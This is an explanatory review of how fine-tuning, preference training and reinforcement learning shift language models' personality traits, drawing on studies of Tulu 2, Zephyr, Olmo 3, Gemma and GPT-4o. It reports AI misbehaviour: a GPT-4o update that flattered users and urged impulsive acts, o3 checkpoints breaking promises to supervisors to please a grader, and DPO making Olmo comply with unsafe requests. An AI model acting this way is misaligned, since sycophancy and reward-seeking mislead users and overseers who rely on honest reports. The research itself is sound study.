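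The value-gap explanation might not hold for traits. Bhatia and colleagues found that the replies in standard preference pairs often differ in style or tone but not in stance, and tone is a large part of what makes a reply seem agreeable. The paired replies in a dataset could take almost the same stance on abortion but differ widely in warmth, in which case preference training should change traits more than opinions.

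Lee and colleagues looked for a gap in traits directly. They trained a classifier on TRAIT to do two jobs, picking out the trait most relevant to a text and deciding whether the text shows a high or low level of it. For example, it labels giving a warm jacket to a homeless person as high agreeableness, and dismissing someone's feelings as low. They then ran it on the data behind Tulu 2 and calculated a balance for each trait:

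balance = percentage of texts rated high − percentage rated low

For preference data, the measure is the balance of the chosen replies minus the balance of the rejected ones. Zero means the chosen and rejected replies lean towards the trait equally.

| Trait | Tulu 2 demonstrations | Tulu 2's score during SFT | UltraFeedback, chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +0.80 | Rose | −0.0043 |
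| Conscientiousness | +2.70 | Rose | −0.0019 |
| Extraversion | −1.56 | Fell | +0.0002 |
| Neuroticism | −0.17 | Fell | −0.0015 |
| Openness | −31.07 | Fell | +0.0025 |
| Psychopathy | −0.26 | Fell | +0.0026 |
| Machiavellianism | −0.01 | Fell | −0.0009 |
| Narcissism | +0.09 | Fell | −0.0007 |

For seven of the eight traits, Tulu 2's score moved in the direction its demonstrations leaned. If each direction were an independent coin toss, at least seven would match about 3.5% of the time, but the traits are related, so the tosses aren't really independent. UltraFeedback's balances are all close to zero, and Tulu 2's scores barely changed during DPO. Both results fit the idea that demonstrations moved the traits because they leaned one way, while the preference pairs had little effect because they barely leaned either way.

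The sizes of the score changes fit the data much less well. Openness has by far the largest imbalance in the demonstrations, yet its score changed the least. Machiavellianism has almost no imbalance, and its score fell by about 28 points. Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.79 between the data and scores averaged over several models, but they left out openness as an outlier. Including it lowers the correlation to about 0.19.

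The two columns of balances also seem to be in different units. The demonstrations' figures look like percentages, since openness could not otherwise reach −31, while UltraFeedback's look like fractions. If so, UltraFeedback's agreeableness figure is −0.43 percentage points, about half the size of the demonstrations' +0.80 and in the opposite direction. The gap in the preference data would still be small, but the table makes it look hundreds of times smaller than the lean in the demonstrations.

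It's also surprising that a surplus of less than one text in a hundred could accompany a 23-point rise in agreeableness. The classifier could miss most of the warmth in the data because it assigns each text to a single trait. For example, a patient, courteous explanation of a spreadsheet formula might count only towards conscientiousness.

Demonstrations may also pass on tendencies that no classifier could find in the text. Liu and colleagues had models with partisan, educational or religious leanings answer 5,000 questions from ordinary tests of commonsense, general knowledge or mathematics, then trained smaller models on those answers. The questions did not ask for opinions, but the smaller models moved towards their teachers' leanings in every combination of teacher, student and test. If traits can spread in the same way, the replies about spreadsheets might have helped make Tulu 2 agreeable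 even where their wording was neutral.

### Zephyr doesn't fit the explanation

If UltraFeedback has almost no trait gap, DPO should have left Zephyr's profile about as stable as Tulu 2's. Instead, Zephyr's agreeableness and openness fell, and its neuroticism rose. The small trait differences in UltraFeedback match only the fall in agreeableness. Its chosen replies were slightly less agreeable than the rejected ones, but they were also slightly less neurotic and slightly more open.

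The penalty for moving away from the SFT model can't explain the contrast, because Tulu 2 uses the same DPO recipe as Zephyr. However, Lee and colleagues' balances describe the dataset used for Tulu 2, so they would not show a gap created by the edits to Zephyr's data.

The two SFT models may also have had different things to learn from the same pairs. The average gap can be low even when some subsets of prompts have large gaps in opposite directions. If Tulu 2 already wrote like the chosen replies in some of these subsets and Zephyr's SFT model did not, the pairs could change one model more than the other. The change might then look larger on TRAIT if Zephyr's SFT model had been almost evenly split between answers on many items.

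DPO can also change a trait that doesn't differ between the chosen and rejected replies. Its loss falls when the chosen reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Suppose that training halves the chosen reply's probability and divides the rejected reply's by ten. With β at 0.1, the loss for that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.62. The lost probability has to go to other replies, which may be more anxious or less kind than either of these. Nobody has shown that this happened to Zephyr, but the possibility means that a dataset with no trait gap doesn't guarantee that the model's traits will stay the same.

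## What changes at each stage of OLMo 3?

Tulu 2 and Zephyr learned from preference pairs whose two replies hardly differed in values or traits. For Olmo 3, Ai2 instead built pairs in which one reply was much worse than the other. Two research groups have used the public checkpoints to follow the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct from base model to finished assistant. Neither group gave it a Big Five test, and the TRAIT scores for the first OLMo don't include the SFT checkpoint. But the two groups measured values, rudeness and sycophancy, which are all related to agreeableness.

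### From web text to assistant

Ettinger and colleagues trained the model in five stages:

| Stage | Amount of data | Where the text or replies came from |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 6 trillion tokens | Mostly web pages, with some instruction data near the end |
| Think SFT | 2.27 million examples | Mostly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 |
| Instruct SFT | 2.15 million examples | Various models, including GPT-4.1 |
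| DPO | About 260,000 pairs | Strong and weak models |
| RLVR | About 172,000 prompts | Olmo 3 itself, scored by programs and a judge model |

Think SFT teaches the model to reason at length before it answers. Instruct SFT starts from that checkpoint and teaches the model to answer directly, so comparing the base model with the Instruct SFT checkpoint shows the combined effects of two rounds of demonstrations. In a test during development, starting from the Think checkpoint raised the Instruct model's average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8.

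About two thirds of the examples in the Think round are math or code. Ordinary chat from WildChat and Open Assistant makes up only 4% of the Think round, compared with 14% of the Instruct round.

About 29% of the prompts in RLVR are general chat. Qwen3 32B scores each reply to these prompts between 0 and 1, using a reference answer where there is one. The developers removed the KL penalty at this stage, so nothing in the reward formula keeps the model close to its DPO checkpoint.

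### Preference pairs without human judges

Nobody compared replies by hand for the DPO stage. The developers made the pairs in several ways:

- Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen reply, and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, wrote the rejected one. This method, delta learning, assumes that the larger model's reply is better.
- A group of models answered the same prompt, and a GPT model judged the replies. The group always included weak models, and the worst reply became the rejected one.
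- For 10,000 longer conversations, the final replies came from either the two Qwen models or GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, with the stronger model's reply always chosen.

The preference data therefore does not record human preferences. However, real users wrote many of the prompts, and the outputs of the GPT and Qwen models may reflect human judgments from those models' training.

Ettinger and colleagues adopted this approach after a more conventional one failed. When they updated the older Olmo 2 method with better models, the average score after DPO was 55.4, no better than the 55.5 they got from the old data. They suspected that nearly all the replies were now good, which left too little contrast between them. Adding weak models raised the score to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst reply raised it to 57.4. Combining these pairs with the Qwen pairs raised it to 60.4.

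The Olmo 3 paper also compares imitation with preference training on the reasoning version of the model. More SFT on Qwen3 32B's replies lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO that paired Qwen3 32B's replies with much worse ones raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. Preference training can evidently teach a model something that it can't learn by copying the better reply. These scores measure skills such as math and coding, so they don't show that the same is true of personality.

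The DPO loss also differs from the standard one, because it divides each reply's term by the reply's length:

loss = −log σ((β / L_chosen) × log [P_new(chosen) / P_SFT(chosen)] − (β / L_rejected) × log [P_new(rejected) / P_SFT(rejected)])

L is the number of tokens in the reply, and β is 5. If both replies have 500 tokens, β / L is 0.01, which makes the loss for that pair the same as in ordinary DPO with a β of 0.01. This β is a tenth of the common setting, so in theory the model is freer to move away from its SFT checkpoint. In practice, the developers limited the amount of data and made only one pass through it, because too much preference training lowered some scores.

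Olmo's benchmark scores show that its replies changed considerably during DPO. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares a model's replies with another model's. The safety score is Ai2's own summary measure.

| Model and test | After Instruct SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AlpacaEval | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| 7B, safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| 32B, AlpacaEval | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
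| 32B, safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

The 7B model's AlpacaEval score roughly doubled during DPO. A judge could prefer the new replies because they were warmer, but also because they were more accurate or better organised.

### Which values changed

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, tested the 7B model on 43,960 queries at each stage. Each query makes the model choose implicitly between two values from a set of 265, such as trauma responsiveness and goal orientation. For each query, Claude Opus 4 had written 14 sample replies that ranged from strongly opposing each value to strongly favoring it. A judge model used these samples to rate how far Olmo's reply favored each value, and the higher-rated value was counted as Olmo's choice.

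The researchers turned the wins into scores with a Bradley-Terry model, the same formula used to fit reward models to preferences. Only the difference between two values' scores matters, so adding 1 to every score would change nothing. For example, the method can show that a model has started to favor kindness over candor, but not that it has become both kinder and more candid.

The ranking of values changed most during Instruct SFT and DPO, less during Think SFT and least during RLVR. Safety-related values, such as age-appropriateness, rose during SFT and fell during DPO, when values such as luxury and sexual freedom rose.

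Think SFT had only a small effect, even though it used about 13 times as many tokens as Instruct SFT. The content of the demonstrations probably mattered more than the amount. Instruct SFT's larger effect could be due to its larger share of chat data or to the new way of answering it taught the model.

The researchers suggest that RLVR changed little because all its rewards were verifiable. That can't be the whole explanation, because a judge model scored the replies to nearly 50,000 of the prompts. The judge's scores may not have strongly favored some values over others, or training may have stopped before the scores had much effect.

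### Refusals explain most of the shift

Many of the values in the test are hard to separate from refusing. For instance, if a user asks for help copying a protected work, the sample reply that most favors intellectual property rights may be a refusal. A model that refuses less would then appear to give less weight to intellectual property, child safety and several other values at once.

The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the fraction of refusals among the sample replies that most favored it. The values' scores often rose or fell in line with their refusal scores. Sun and colleagues conclude that most of the change during DPO came from Olmo becoming less likely to refuse.

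They wrote a second set of queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would answer, and none of the sample replies were refusals. Changes in values were still related to the original refusal scores, but less strongly. A wider tendency towards caution may therefore have changed too, though the second test can't measure how much of the original shift this explains.

The researchers then tried to predict the changes during DPO without training the model:

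1. They ran the SFT model on both replies in each preference pair and subtracted its internal activations for the rejected reply from those for the chosen one.
2. They averaged these differences to find the overall direction in which the data should push the model.
3. They used the sample replies to find a direction for each value, then measured how well it lined up with the push from the data.
4. They ranked the values by this result and compared the ranking with the actual changes after DPO.

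The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.741, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation. This is a strong result for a method that needs no training run, but the method may mostly be predicting that Olmo will refuse less. Many of the value directions overlap, so a method that detected only this change could rank many values correctly.

Two further experiments show why the gap between chosen and rejected replies isn't enough to predict what DPO will do. In the first, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected replies in a smaller set of Olmo's preference pairs. Refusal-related values then rose, and the overall changes were larger than with the original order. The gap was the same size in both orders, but DPO apparently strengthened the caution that SFT had taught more easily than it weakened it.

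In the second, they used pairs from a harmlessness dataset. The model became less safe, even though the chosen replies were safer than the rejected ones. The chosen replies were much less safe than what Olmo would have written, so learning to prefer them could make it less safe. Something similar may happen with agreeableness. If both replies in a pair are colder than the model's own, DPO could make the model colder even when the warmer one is chosen.

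### How far each stage lets a model be pushed

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for four persona vectors in Olmo 3 7B: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that raises or lowers the expression of a trait.

To find the impolite vector, they had the model continue text about Alex, a character with no patience for social niceties. They then described Alex as warm, patient and attentive, and had the model write another set of continuations. A judge model discarded any that were incoherent or didn't show the intended character. The vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets:

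v = average(impolite continuations) − average(warm continuations)

To steer a model, they added this vector to its activations while it wrote:

new activation = old activation + c × m × v / |v|

Here m is the typical size of the model's activations, |v| is the length of the vector, and c sets the strength of the push. The judge scored replies from 0 to 100 for the trait. The response to steering is the score with the push minus the score without it.

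The researchers could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. Traits may form even earlier, but the method can't detect them until the model can write coherent text. The early vectors were rough versions of the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (where 1 means the same direction), but they could still steer the finished assistant, so later training had not erased the directions. Humor developed much more slowly and had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

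Moskvoretskii and colleagues then compared how the model responded to steering after each later stage. SFT reduced its response only to the impolite vector, which fits the polite tone of typical demonstrations. Its responses to the evil and sycophantic vectors fell during DPO, and RLVR had little further effect.

The response to the evil vector seemed to rise during SFT. The researchers suggest this is because vectors are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models. That could explain the rise when they extracted and tested a vector on the same checkpoint, but they also saw it with vectors from the base model. Another possible cause is the change in prompts, because the base model continued stories about Alex while the later checkpoints answered in a chat format. The drops during DPO are easier to trust because the format was the same before and after.

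The study was also repeated on Apertus 8B, another open model. Its finished assistant generally resisted steering less than Olmo did, except when steered towards evil. Apertus was not tested between SFT and preference training, so this result can't confirm which stage was responsible.

### Safer in one sense and less safe in another

The two studies seem to disagree about DPO because they measured different things. Sun and colleagues measured the values in Olmo's ordinary replies and found that it became less safe. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how much its replies changed under steering and found that it became harder to push towards evil. A model might readily help with a risky request but still be hard to turn into a character who enjoys hurting people. Complying with a harmful request doesn't require malice, and the model may do it in a friendly tone.

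Sycophancy raises another problem, because a smaller response to steering doesn't always mean that a model shows less of the trait. These scores are invented:

| | Score without steering | Score with steering | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| After DPO | 30 | 60 | 30 |

Here the response to steering falls by 20 points because the model's replies without steering have become more sycophantic. This could be part of what happened to Olmo. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that Olmo agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO. We would need the scores with and without steering, not just the difference, to know whether Olmo became less sycophantic or only harder to steer further toward sycophancy.

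### What the preference data taught

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire looked for the cause of such changes in Dolci, the dataset used in Olmo 3's later training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's demonstrations and then applied DPO with its preference pairs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They predicted what DPO would strengthen by comparing the features in chosen and rejected replies.

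Across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the features changed (an R² of 0.9). For particular types of prompt, the figure fell to 58%. Many of these types each made up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effects were harder to detect.

The model's safety score fell after DPO. According to Ai2 (2026), Goodfire traced part of the problem to preference pairs in which the preferred reply complied with an unsafe request and the rejected reply did not. In one example, the SFT model refused and redirected the user, while the DPO model mostly did what the user asked and added disclaimers.

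Delta learning could easily produce such pairs. If Qwen3 32B answers a dangerous question and Qwen3 0.6B declines, the method labels the answer as preferred, regardless of which reply is safer. It is unclear from the published accounts how many of the harmful pairs arose this way.

Ai2 describes the loss of safety as a change in Olmo itself, and the Llama experiment suggests that the loss doesn't depend on Olmo's pretraining. However, Ettinger and colleagues measured almost the same safety score for the 7B model before and after DPO. Compliance may have increased mainly for certain requests, such as those that present dangerous instructions as fiction, and an overall score can hide that.

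Bhalla and colleagues also found more sycophancy after DPO when users proposed speculative physics ideas. The DPO model was more likely to adopt the user's framing than to correct it. Other changes, such as adding more links to replies on sensitive topics, had little to do with values. DPO also made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which one group of prompts requested.

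These findings complicate Bhatia and colleagues' value-gap explanation for ordinary preference pairs. Olmo's developers deliberately widened the quality gap between the better and worse replies. The replies also differed in other ways, and DPO can reinforce any consistent difference, so it could make the model refuse less even though the developers were not trying to do that.

### What this means for agreeableness

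The impolite vector is the closest match to agreeableness, because its opposite is a warm, patient and attentive character. Olmo became harder to steer towards rudeness during SFT, which is consistent with the rise in Tulu 2's agreeableness at that stage. But a model that resists steering isn't necessarily kinder by default, and the change in prompt format makes this result weaker evidence than a TRAIT score would be.

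A separate experiment by Bhalla and colleagues suggests that little data is needed to change a model's manner. They trained a separate model for each of several traits, including cheerfulness and conflict avoidance. They rewrote 5% of the SFT replies to show the trait, then, for 5% of the prompts, added DPO pairs in which only the chosen reply showed it. The trained models showed these traits in reply to ordinary test prompts. This makes it more plausible that Tulu 2's demonstrations could have a large effect even though a classifier found only a slight surplus of agreeable texts. However, that surplus was below 1%, compared with the 5% used in this experiment.

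The researchers changed both stages because preference training is unlikely to teach a trait that the SFT model almost never shows, at least without damaging the model in other ways. If this is also true of warmth, DPO would depend on SFT to make warm replies common enough to reinforce.

DPO's effect on Olmo's agreeableness is harder to predict. A model that refuses less might seem more accommodating, but it might also write the kind of cruel roast that Llama 2 learned from demonstrations to decline. TRAIT might not detect either change, because its items have no option to refuse. Tulu 2's score stayed flat even though the model refused more, so Olmo's could also stay flat if it refuses less.

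Researchers could check this by giving TRAIT to the five public checkpoints. The Think SFT checkpoint would be especially useful for testing whether a model becomes agreeable after more than two million demonstrations, mostly math and code, before it has learned from much ordinary conversation.

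## When does preference training change the profile?

Preference training changes a trait when the preferred replies consistently show more or less of it than the rejected ones. Ordinary preference data has little of this contrast, although Zephyr's profile changed anyway. When researchers deliberately create the contrast, a few hundred pairs of replies can be enough to change a model's behaviour. The contrast can also arise by accident, as probably happened in 2025 when an update to ChatGPT made it flatter its users.

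### Pairs that differ in a chosen trait

In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared SFT and DPO on the same personality data. They first trained five specialist models, one for each trait, on 846,304 Facebook posts by people with known Big Five scores. The specialists then influenced another model's word choices as it wrote replies in 10,000 everyday social situations. Each situation has one high and one low reply for each trait, making 100,000 replies in all.

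In SFT, a model learned to reproduce the replies at the desired level of a trait. DPO used the same replies as the chosen ones and replies from the opposite level as the rejected ones. For agreeableness, a pair might contain a kind answer and a cold one for the same situation.

The researchers trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 Instruct, then gave them the BFI and a 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO. These are the agreeableness scores, from 1 to 5, for the high and low versions of each model:

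| Model and questionnaire | Untrained, no instruction | Instruction only (high / low) | SFT (high / low) | DPO (high / low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, BFI | 3.0 | 4.9 / 2.4 | 5.0 / 1.2 | 4.8 / 1.0 |
| 8B, IPIP-NEO | 3.2 | 4.6 / 2.3 | 4.0 / 1.8 | 4.5 / 1.2 |
| 70B, BFI | 4.6 | 4.9 / 1.5 | 5.0 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 1.8 |
| 70B, IPIP-NEO | 4.0 | 4.8 / 1.1 | 4.9 / 1.0 | 4.9 / 1.0 |

The study found no substantial difference between SFT and DPO. Averaged over all five traits, both models and both questionnaires, the gap between the high and low versions was about 3.2 points out of a possible 4 after either method.

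However, this test had little chance of distinguishing the two methods. The trained models still received an instruction that named the trait and the level, and that instruction alone produced an average gap of 3.0 points. Many scores were also at or near the end of the scale. For agreeableness, training made an obvious difference only to the low version of the smaller model. Meta had already put both models through SFT and preference training, so the experiment doesn't show what either method would do to a base model.

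The methods differed more in their side effects. The 70B model averaged 54.5 on a set of reasoning benchmarks before training, 60.4 after SFT towards high agreeableness, and 49.7 after DPO towards the same goal.

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, tested whether a character would persist without an instruction. They gave 11 personas, such as sarcastic, loving and sycophantic, to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The training had three steps:

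1. They wrote about ten first-person statements describing each persona.
2. Another model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts while playing the persona. The model in training answered the same prompts in its usual manner. DPO then treated the in-character replies as chosen and the usual ones as rejected.
3. The model, now partly in character, wrote 10,000 reflections on itself and 2,000 conversations with itself. SFT then trained it on this text.

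To test whether the personas lasted, the researchers had the original model answer a question in its ordinary voice, then asked the trained model to "Tell me more". A classifier predicted which persona the second reply came from. Its F1 score, which both missed and mistaken identifications lower, would be 1 if every prediction were correct and about 0.09 if the predictions were random.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
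|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

DPO evidently produced much of the persona, and SFT made it hold up better after an ordinary first reply. But the DPO loss included a small extra term that directly raised the probability of the chosen replies, as SFT does.

The preference data could also override differences between the starting models. Maiya and colleagues ranked about 150 traits by how often each model chose to express them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training towards the loving persona. Replacing the personas in the recipe with descriptions of the Big Five can also raise or lower each of those traits in Llama 3.1 8B, including when measured on TRAIT.

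These characters weaken outside chat. When the same models send emails while using tools to complete a task, the classifier's F1 score on the emails is 0.29 to 0.55, compared with 0.86 to 0.94 on chat replies. Most of the drop seems to come from the tool-using setup, and some from the email format. A personality score from chat-like questions may therefore overstate how strongly a model will show the character in other work.

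### Gemma's frustration

Distress is closer to neuroticism than to agreeableness, but it shows the sharpest contrast between demonstrations and preference training. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models impossible puzzles and ordinary questions, then rejected every answer. A judge model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted 5 or more as high.

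In eight-turn conversations, more than 70% of the results from Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, showed high frustration. The rate was below 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

The researchers then compared base models with the assistants trained from them. Because base models aren't trained to use a chat format, the researchers gave each model the opening of a reply and had it write the rest. The openings came from 20 of Gemma's frustrated replies, which Claude paraphrased to remove Gemma's style. Some openings ended after 20 tokens, before any emotion appeared, and others ended just before the first emotional words.

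The base versions of Gemma, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo behaved broadly alike. On the puzzles, none averaged more than 1.5 for frustration. On the text questions, the averages ranged from 1.5 for Qwen to 2.3 for OLMo, and OLMo had the most high-frustration continuations:

| Base model | High-frustration continuations, text questions |
|---|---|
| OLMo | 14% |
| Gemma | 8% |
| Qwen | 5% |

Instruction training raised frustration in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. When the opening was still neutral, the Gemma assistant became highly frustrated in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base model. The rate was 0% for the Qwen and OLMo assistants.

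Soligo and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of SFT from those of later stages because they had no access to Gemma's intermediate checkpoints. Google DeepMind found negative emotion after SFT alone in the related Gemini family, which suggests that preference training may not be needed to produce it, though it could still have worsened it in Gemma.

Soligo and colleagues next tried to make the Gemma assistant's replies calmer. To collect calm examples, they added reassuring messages to the puzzles and kept only the replies that scored 0 or 1 for frustration. They used SFT to train the model to reproduce these replies. For DPO, they paired them with replies that scored 3 or more on the same puzzles.

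| | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 650 calm replies and 500 ordinary examples | 280 pairs |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 1 |
| Approximate number of training updates | 288 | 35 |
| High-frustration replies | No reduction | From 35% to 0.3% |
| Average reply length on one set of puzzles (447 words before) | 836 words | 433 words |

DPO reduced frustration with about an eighth as many updates as SFT, at half the learning rate. The preference pairs contained only number puzzles, but frustration also fell on text questions. Training on a second SFT dataset, in which the model played an enthusiastic teacher, slightly increased frustration.

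The reverse happened with Tulu 2, whose agreeableness rose during SFT and stayed flat during DPO. Soligo and colleagues suspect that SFT failed partly because it made Gemma wordier, which left more room for emotional remarks.

The calm replies may also have been poor demonstrations. One that scored 0 for frustration still includes "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". SFT would teach the model to write that apology too. The rejected replies also apologise a great deal, so in DPO the apologies would mostly cancel out, and the model would learn from the difference in frustration. This fits Lambert's argument that comparisons can teach a model what to avoid.

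Despite this result, demonstrations can reduce distress. In Google DeepMind's experiments, a different set of SFT prompts reduced negative emotion in Gemini. DPO made Gemma's distress spirals much less likely to start but didn't teach the model to recover from one. When Soligo and colleagues gave the DPO-trained Gemma the beginning of an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations still showed high frustration, about the same as for the base model.

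### Traits that nobody set out to reward

Researchers chose which trait to change in these experiments, but in ordinary reinforcement learning a trait can become more common because it tends to occur in replies that earn a high reward for another reason.

The formula for RLHF's best possible model, with its factor of exp(reward / β), shows how. If we write s for 1 / β, then raising s slightly changes the average level of a trait at this rate:

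rate of change = covariance(reward, trait)

The covariance is positive when replies with more of the trait tend to earn more reward. For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, it becomes:

rate of change = p × (1 − p) × reward gap

Here p is the share of replies that have the trait, and the reward gap is the average reward of those replies minus the average reward of the rest. With the same gap, a trait found in half the replies spreads about five times as fast as one found in 5% of them, and a trait found in none cannot spread.

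*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In a toy model, the reward depended only on an action's quality, but some actions also had a trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a full-size training process. The SFT checkpoint helped predict which behaviours the finished model would show, but reinforcement learning could greatly change how often they appeared. Predictions improved when the developers combined a behaviour's frequency after SFT with its advantage under the reward.

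An update to ChatGPT illustrates how much the choice of reward can matter. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its chat models with SFT and then with reinforcement learning that combines several rewards. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI also believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

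A small change in the mixture could have a large effect. Suppose that flattering replies earn 0.1 less than frank ones from the main reward but 0.6 more from user ratings. Suppose also that the SFT model flatters users in 20% of its replies and that β is 0.1. With these invented numbers, the best possible model would behave as follows:

| | Main reward only | 80% main reward, 20% user ratings |
|---|---|---|
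| Reward gap (flattering minus frank) | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Odds of flattery multiplied by | 0.37 | 1.49 |
| Flattering replies after training | 8% | 27% |

The main reward still counts four times as much as user ratings, yet flattery goes from falling to rising.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that a reward can make a deployed model more sycophantic, but the update wasn't a controlled experiment because it also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed.

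### Pleasing the grader

A model can also learn to aim at the reward itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training.

The researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents that described opposite preferences. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task where it had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and completing the work. These are the rates at which the copies broke the promise:

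| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw the documents, so most of the difference came from the copy that believed the grader wanted honesty. Later checkpoints also followed the grader's supposed coding-style preferences more strongly across 14 coding evaluations.

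This doesn't make o3 more agreeable towards users, because the model often sided with the grader against them. But it makes personality scores harder to interpret. A model that writes warmly because it expects a grader to reward warmth may score as agreeable on a test but behave differently when it expects a different reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a general account of why such traits spread. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments. Working out what the grader wants is one such strategy because it can help with almost any task, whereas a trick for one kind of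 math problem helps only with those problems.

The same reasoning might apply to warmth. If graders slightly preferred warm replies to many kinds of prompts, training would reinforce warmth across all of them, whereas it would reinforce a recipe-specific habit only on recipe prompts. Nobody appears to have tested this for agreeableness.

The o3 result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and did not find the same effect. The training of o3 and Olmo 3 differed in many ways, so it is unclear whether Olmo 3's had too little reinforcement learning, the wrong kind, or some other feature that prevented the effect.

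### A flat agreeableness score can miss sycophancy

TRAIT and the BFI score a model as agreeable when it chooses or endorses kind and cooperative answers. Preference training might leave that score unchanged while making the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

A model that became more flattering could still have about the same average agreeableness, partly because the trait has several facets. It might score higher on compliance for giving way to users, but lower on straightforwardness for praising them insincerely.

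Another reason is that TRAIT never tests whether the model gives in when a user rejects its correct answer. A DPO stage that affected only that behaviour could leave the score unchanged.

Tulu 2's flat agreeableness score doesn't rule out a rise in sycophancy during DPO. Even tests of sycophancy gave conflicting results for Tulu 3 at that stage, so a test of agreeableness could easily miss a change in sycophancy.

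This gap mattered in practice with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI checks new models on personality as well as skills such as math and coding, and its behavioural evaluations of the update generally looked good. Users in a small trial also seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

Training can also separate kindness from flattery. Maiya and colleagues described their loving persona as validating feelings and offering hope, and their sycophantic persona as always agreeing and excusing the user's mistakes. They also trained a "flourishing" persona, which tells people hard truths for their own good. It favoured many of the same positive traits as the loving persona but placed more weight on ethics and less on sycophancy.

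When researchers use a version of the same recipe to make Llama 3.1 8B less agreeable, it complies with more harmful requests. Their description of agreeableness includes both compliance and concern for others, so lowering it may weaken the concern that leads the model to refuse as well as its tendency to give in.

### Contrast, the tie to the SFT model and the amount of training

The contrast between preferred and rejected replies appears to matter most. In the Gemma experiment, the same model wrote both replies in each pair, so they shared much of their style and differed mainly in frustration. In *Open Character Training*, the rejected replies came from the model being trained, so DPO moved it away from its current manner. UltraFeedback's replies came from many models and differed in many ways, but the preferred and rejected replies differed little in traits on average.

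The contrast also has to involve something the model does only some of the time, because p × (1 − p) in the formula above approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. DPO can partly avoid this problem for a trait the model never shows, because the chosen replies can come from another model, as they did in *Open Character Training*.

This may help explain why rewarding a trait directly works better in some models than in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic scenarios, and behaviour improved well beyond the areas covered in training. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, after 100 training steps, but found much weaker effects in two other models. They suspect that newer models have less room to improve and that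 their synthetic data was not good enough to help those models.

The constraint that keeps the model close to the SFT model seems to matter less than its place in the formulas suggests. The Gemma and *Open Character Training* experiments both produced large changes with the common β of 0.1, even though the latter added a further penalty for moving away from the starting model. Olmo 3's developers removed the KL penalty during RLVR, yet the model's values changed less then than at any other stage. A weak constraint allows a trait to change, but the reward still has to favor that change. The constraint probably matters most when the data favors a trait only slightly, because it then determines whether the model changes a little or a lot.

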